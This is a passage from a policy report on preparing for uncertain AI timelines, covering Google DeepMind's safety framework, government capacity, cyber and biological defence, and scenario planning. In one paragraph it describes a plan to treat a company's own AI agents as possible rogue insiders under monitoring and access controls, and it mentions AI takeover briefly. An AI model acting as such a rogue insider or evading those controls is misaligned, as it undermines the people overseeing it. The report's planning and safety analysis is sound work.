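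Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Its latest sacrifices look small. Lifland estimates that the late training run sets Anthropic back by days and the 14-day wait by weeks. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected much harm to the business.

The charge describes the incentives fairly, but an early date alone doesn't justify racing. The AI Futures Project expects SAR in 2027 and wants everyone to stop. To justify racing on the same forecast, a company must also believe that its rivals won't stop and that the world will be safer if it leads. Outsiders should ask for evidence for those two beliefs, because a better timeline forecast can't provide it.

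## What should laboratories and governments prepare before the date is known?

Any preparation that takes longer than the likely warning has to begin before anyone knows the date. If AI then comes late, the money may have done little, unless the preparation is useful anyway. A break-even calculation shows how much that everyday usefulness matters:

chance of early arrival needed = (value of the best other use of the money − value of the preparation if AI comes late) ÷ extra value if AI comes early

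"Early" here means too soon for the planner to put the work off. Suppose a government could do 100 units of good by spending its money elsewhere. Spending the same money on better cyber defence would do 80 units of good against today's criminals, and another 1,000 if AI arrives early. The defence is therefore worth buying if the chance of early arrival is above 2%. An emergency measure with the same price and the same benefit in an early arrival, but no everyday use, needs a chance above 10%. If "early" means within two years, both measures could wait under the concentrated forecast with a five-year median, which gives a 1% chance, but both are justified under the broad forecast, which gives 26%.

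The table gives rough judgements about the main candidates.

| Preparation | Lead time | Cost if AI comes late | Use at any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a company's own AI agents | Weeks to months | Some slower work | High |
| Security against theft of models | Months to several years | Slower research every year | High |
| Foundational safety research | Years to decades | Low, since late arrival suits it | High if the theory is right |
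| Government technical staff | One to two years | Salaries | High |
| Capacity to test AI | One to three years | Constant rewriting of tests | High |
| Powers to make companies report | One to two years | Low | High |
| Cyber defence | Months to several years | Low, since attacks happen already | High |
| Biological defence | Months for masks, years for vaccines | Stockpiles expire | High |
| Support for displaced workers | Months for payments, years for retraining | Low for payments, high for the wrong courses | Mixed |

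### Google DeepMind's plan for an unknown date

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* how a company could plan without knowing when powerful AI will arrive. They call timelines highly uncertain but find it plausible that it will arrive by 2030. They define powerful AI as AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They argue that timelines are uncertain because published forecasts vary widely and technology forecasters have a poor record. In 1960, for instance, the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

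Shah and colleagues conclude that a developer needs an "anytime" approach, meaning safeguards it can put in place quickly whenever they are needed. They therefore focus on methods that fit into how companies already build models, such as monitoring, access controls and tests for dangerous abilities. They leave out foundational research that could take many years, although they think it could make AI safer still.

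Anytime safeguards protect a company against being wrong about the date, but not about the technology. Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep using broadly the same methods. If those methods stop producing progress, the company will have less need for the safeguards. Shah and colleagues accept that many of their plans will no longer fit if a new method replaces the current ones. They also assume that models' abilities won't jump without a large increase in computing power or research effort, which would let the company test its safeguards on weaker models first.

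Google DeepMind's later documents follow the anytime principle only in part. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists critical levels of dangerous ability and sets "alert thresholds" below them. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds to keep an adequate "safety buffer". In April 2026, it also added lower levels for less severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before models reach the critical levels.

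However, the framework also lets the company wait until a model has reached a level before choosing specific safeguards, because the company can't always anticipate which will be appropriate. Waiting is reasonable for a filter that engineers can install in a week, but not for anything that takes years to prepare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes the related criticism that Google DeepMind appeared to write its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe, after assessing a model's abilities instead of beforehand.

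Google DeepMind may use information about its own progress to judge how close it is to automating AI research. That leaves room for judgement, because its October report of no significant speed-up and its chief's November remarks, covered by The News International, suggest different answers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the April update as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

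Google DeepMind's most direct use of the anytime idea came in June 2026, with a plan that treats its AI agents as possible rogue insiders. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (2026), the plan borrows heavily from ordinary cybersecurity and is meant to limit the harm if alignment fails. Security teams already know how to restrict and monitor untrustworthy employees, so the company doesn't have to wait for a scientific breakthrough.

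### Security upgrades or longer research?

Security upgrades and foundational research can both take years, but a half-finished security programme already makes a company harder to steal from, whereas a half-finished theory may be useless unless AI can complete it. Security also remains useful if the company changes how it builds AI.

The main drawback of strict security is that it slows researchers down for as long as it lasts. Suppose it takes up 3% of their time until the milestone arrives. The average wait is 5.4 years under the concentrated forecast and 13.3 under the broad one, so a company would lose about two months and nearly five months of research, respectively. That is a modest loss for protecting its most valuable models, but a company that expects its rivals to skip the same precautions may be unwilling to accept it.

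Under its framework, Google DeepMind can accept a lower level of security than recommended if, for example, that level matches what others apply to similar models. The company also warns that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. A common standard would help, but companies would need time to agree on one, which is another reason to begin preparing before the danger is close.

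A small team doing foundational research costs little compared with training a model, and it can achieve the most if AI comes late. Shah and colleagues left this research out of a paper about what a company could do soon, but that is no reason for the company to stop funding it. A laboratory with a broad forecast has good reason to start the slowest security work now and keep a small group on long-term research. If its forecast is concentrated on 2027, nearly all of that effort should go to security measures it can finish in months.

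### What governments can build now

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI, ways of tracking its progress, and forums for international coordination. They expect these investments to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from methods that nobody uses today.

Technical staff should come first, because the other preparations depend on them. A government without experts can't write a good test or tell whether a company's report leaves out something important. Experts hired early can also work on the AI that public services already use.

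Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, so to evaluate AI systems, a government needs a team that keeps writing new tests more than it needs any particular set of them. Sarma and colleagues want more funding for bodies outside AI companies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. They also think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerged in the late 2020s.

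Companies are best placed to measure how much AI speeds up their own research, but each has reasons not to publish the figures if others don't. Sarma and colleagues suggest voluntary industry commitments or information-sharing that a government helps to arrange. A legal duty to report would be more dependable, because a company couldn't drop it when the figures became embarrassing. The duty takes little effort to maintain, but parliament has to pass it before the acceleration it is meant to reveal.

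Sarma and colleagues think support for displaced workers can wait longer, because governments can respond to job losses as they appear. This is truer of payments than of retraining. Payments can start within weeks if officials have already designed the scheme, whereas retraining depends on predicting which jobs will remain. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials, shows how badly retraining could turn out. In one scenario, displaced workers move into care, hospitality and construction for much lower pay. In the fastest scenario, only half of them find new work.

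### Using the time before an ability spreads

Cyber and biological defences have a more specific deadline, which is when dangerous abilities become available to criminals and terrorists. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that governments should use the time before then to strengthen society's defences, instead of indefinitely trying to stop these abilities from spreading.

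She argues that a given ability gets cheaper to run over time. The first model that can help a novice hack a power grid might need a world-class computing cluster, but often only a couple of years later, a laptop with a high-end gaming chip can do the same job. Officials can keep track of the few companies with the most advanced models, but to stop a given ability from spreading, they would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

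*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years. If the cost fell tenfold a year, which is within the range of recent price falls, the same drop would take three years.

Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. For any defence that fits inside the buffer, a government can wait for the ability to come into view and doesn't need to forecast the date. Longer work has to start earlier:

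head start needed = lead time − length of the buffer

With a two-year buffer, a one-year programme of software repairs needs no head start, but a four-year programme to replace old equipment needs a two-year head start. With a six-month buffer, the repairs need a six-month head start and the replacement needs one of three and a half years. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of models that anyone can download, or by testing models earlier to see which dangerous abilities are coming.

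Toner's examples for cyber defence include training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the best available AI into common defensive software before attackers have it. For biological defence, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many diseases. She says she is an expert in neither field and offers these only as illustrations. Most of them would also help against ordinary hackers and natural pandemics, so they would be worthwhile even if advanced AI had only a small chance of arriving early. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm an AI capability does once it has spread.

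This strategy could fail if progress is very fast. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She is much less hopeful about adaptation as a defence against AI takeover. People have often adapted to criminals' use of new technologies, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

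### Cheap steps first

Flood planners face a similar problem, because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, using the Rhine delta as their example. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough and map which measures could follow it. They begin with steps that keep the later ones possible, and watch for the conditions that require a switch.

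A government could use the same method to protect power and water companies from AI-assisted hacking. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | When to start | Time needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List weak systems and rehearse running them offline | Now | 6 months | $20 million |
| Design replacements for old control equipment | Now | 2 years | $100 million |
| Repair software and install AI defences | When a leading model can break into a typical company in tests | 1 year | $300 million |
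| Build and install the replacements | When repaired systems still fail the tests | 2 years after the designs are ready | $5 billion |
| Run weak systems offline | When attackers have the ability and the replacements aren't ready | Days, after rehearsal | $1 billion a year |

Suppose tests show that repairs won't be enough, and attackers will have the same ability in a year. The replacements take four years without designs and two years with them, so having designs ready cuts the time the companies have to run offline from three years to one. That saves $2 billion, so spending $100 million on designs early is worth it if this situation has more than a 5% chance of arising. The government doesn't have to commit the $5 billion until it has much better evidence.

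Mapping the steps also helps planners avoid early choices that block later ones. A ten-year maintenance contract might be the cheapest way to repair the old equipment, but it would make replacing that equipment much more expensive. The method still relies on tests that, like any other trigger, can miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

### Official scenarios

Some official bodies now describe several possible futures instead of forecasting a date. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), sets out four. AI progress could stall, slow down, continue until AI can do many digital tasks that take people a month, or accelerate until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of them, and gave no probabilities.

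The Government Office for Science published five scenarios in June 2026, also without probabilities. In the fastest, called "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. Leaving out probabilities avoids an argument about numbers, but makes it easier for a department to plan for the future it likes best.

Both sets are already somewhat out of date. In the OECD's slowest scenario, AI in 2030 can do a range of tasks that take people hours. METR's tests in 2026 had already reached 16-hour coding tasks, at the limit of what they could measure. At the other end, "Take-Off" comes later than the median of Lifland and colleagues' November forecast for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), a roughly equal level of ability. A new scenario for 2027 would need to appear quickly. The office developed its first set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, in 2023 but didn't publish it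 until April 2025.

It is harder to tell whether the scenarios have changed what governments do. The Government Office for Science says departments have used the first set to stress-test policies. The OECD paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Both suggest that people use the scenarios, but neither shows that a government changed a budget or a law as a result. It would be better evidence if a department named the spending or the legal clause it changed after a stress test.

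### What to tell ministers

In his Forethought essay, Ord describes two mistakes that he considers all too common in policy. One is to pick a convenient date from the credible range. The other is to wait for certainty. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when it will be too late for anything but "the most knee-jerk responses".

METR's findings at Anthropic have narrowed several forecasts since Ord wrote, so waiting has produced some useful information. But those forecasts predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a government that needs 18 months to pass a law and train inspectors would already be too late for much of that year.

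Advisers who name a single year to prevent these mistakes create another problem. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. If AI takes much longer, people who warned about it could lose influence while there is still time to prepare.

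A wide range can also fail if the minister hears only "nobody knows". Giving a few probabilities and the lead time of a decision helps. An adviser might say that the milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2030, and that inspectors hired today will be ready in 18 months. The adviser can also explain in advance that if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the chance of it arriving by the end of 2030 will fall from 60% to (60 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30), or about 43%. The minister would then understand that arrival by the end of 2027 had always been unlikely and that the danger remained.

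The adviser should also say whether the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, as the November forecasts for SAR do. If governments slow AI down and 2027 passes without the predicted advance, critics may call the forecast a false alarm even though the slowdown prevented the advance.

### Money that could fight present harms

Sarma and colleagues also set out the case against giving early arrival too much weight. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't be spent on present problems. Badly designed or premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups and hold back defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued, and people can justify almost any amount of spending by appealing to a possible catastrophe.

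Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* accepts that people could misuse AI but stresses how much drastic intervention can require. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took international inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. Toner makes the same comparison, and her alternative, stronger defences, avoids much of this objection.

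The objection about present harms is strongest against preparations that are useful only if AI comes early. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the same money could do 150 units of good against present harms instead of 100. Cyber defence would then be worth funding only if the chance of early arrival were at least 7%, up from 2%, and the emergency measure only if it were at least 15%, up from 10%. A government that puts the chance at 10% should therefore pay for the cyber defence and leave the emergency measure as a draft, which takes only a few officials' time.
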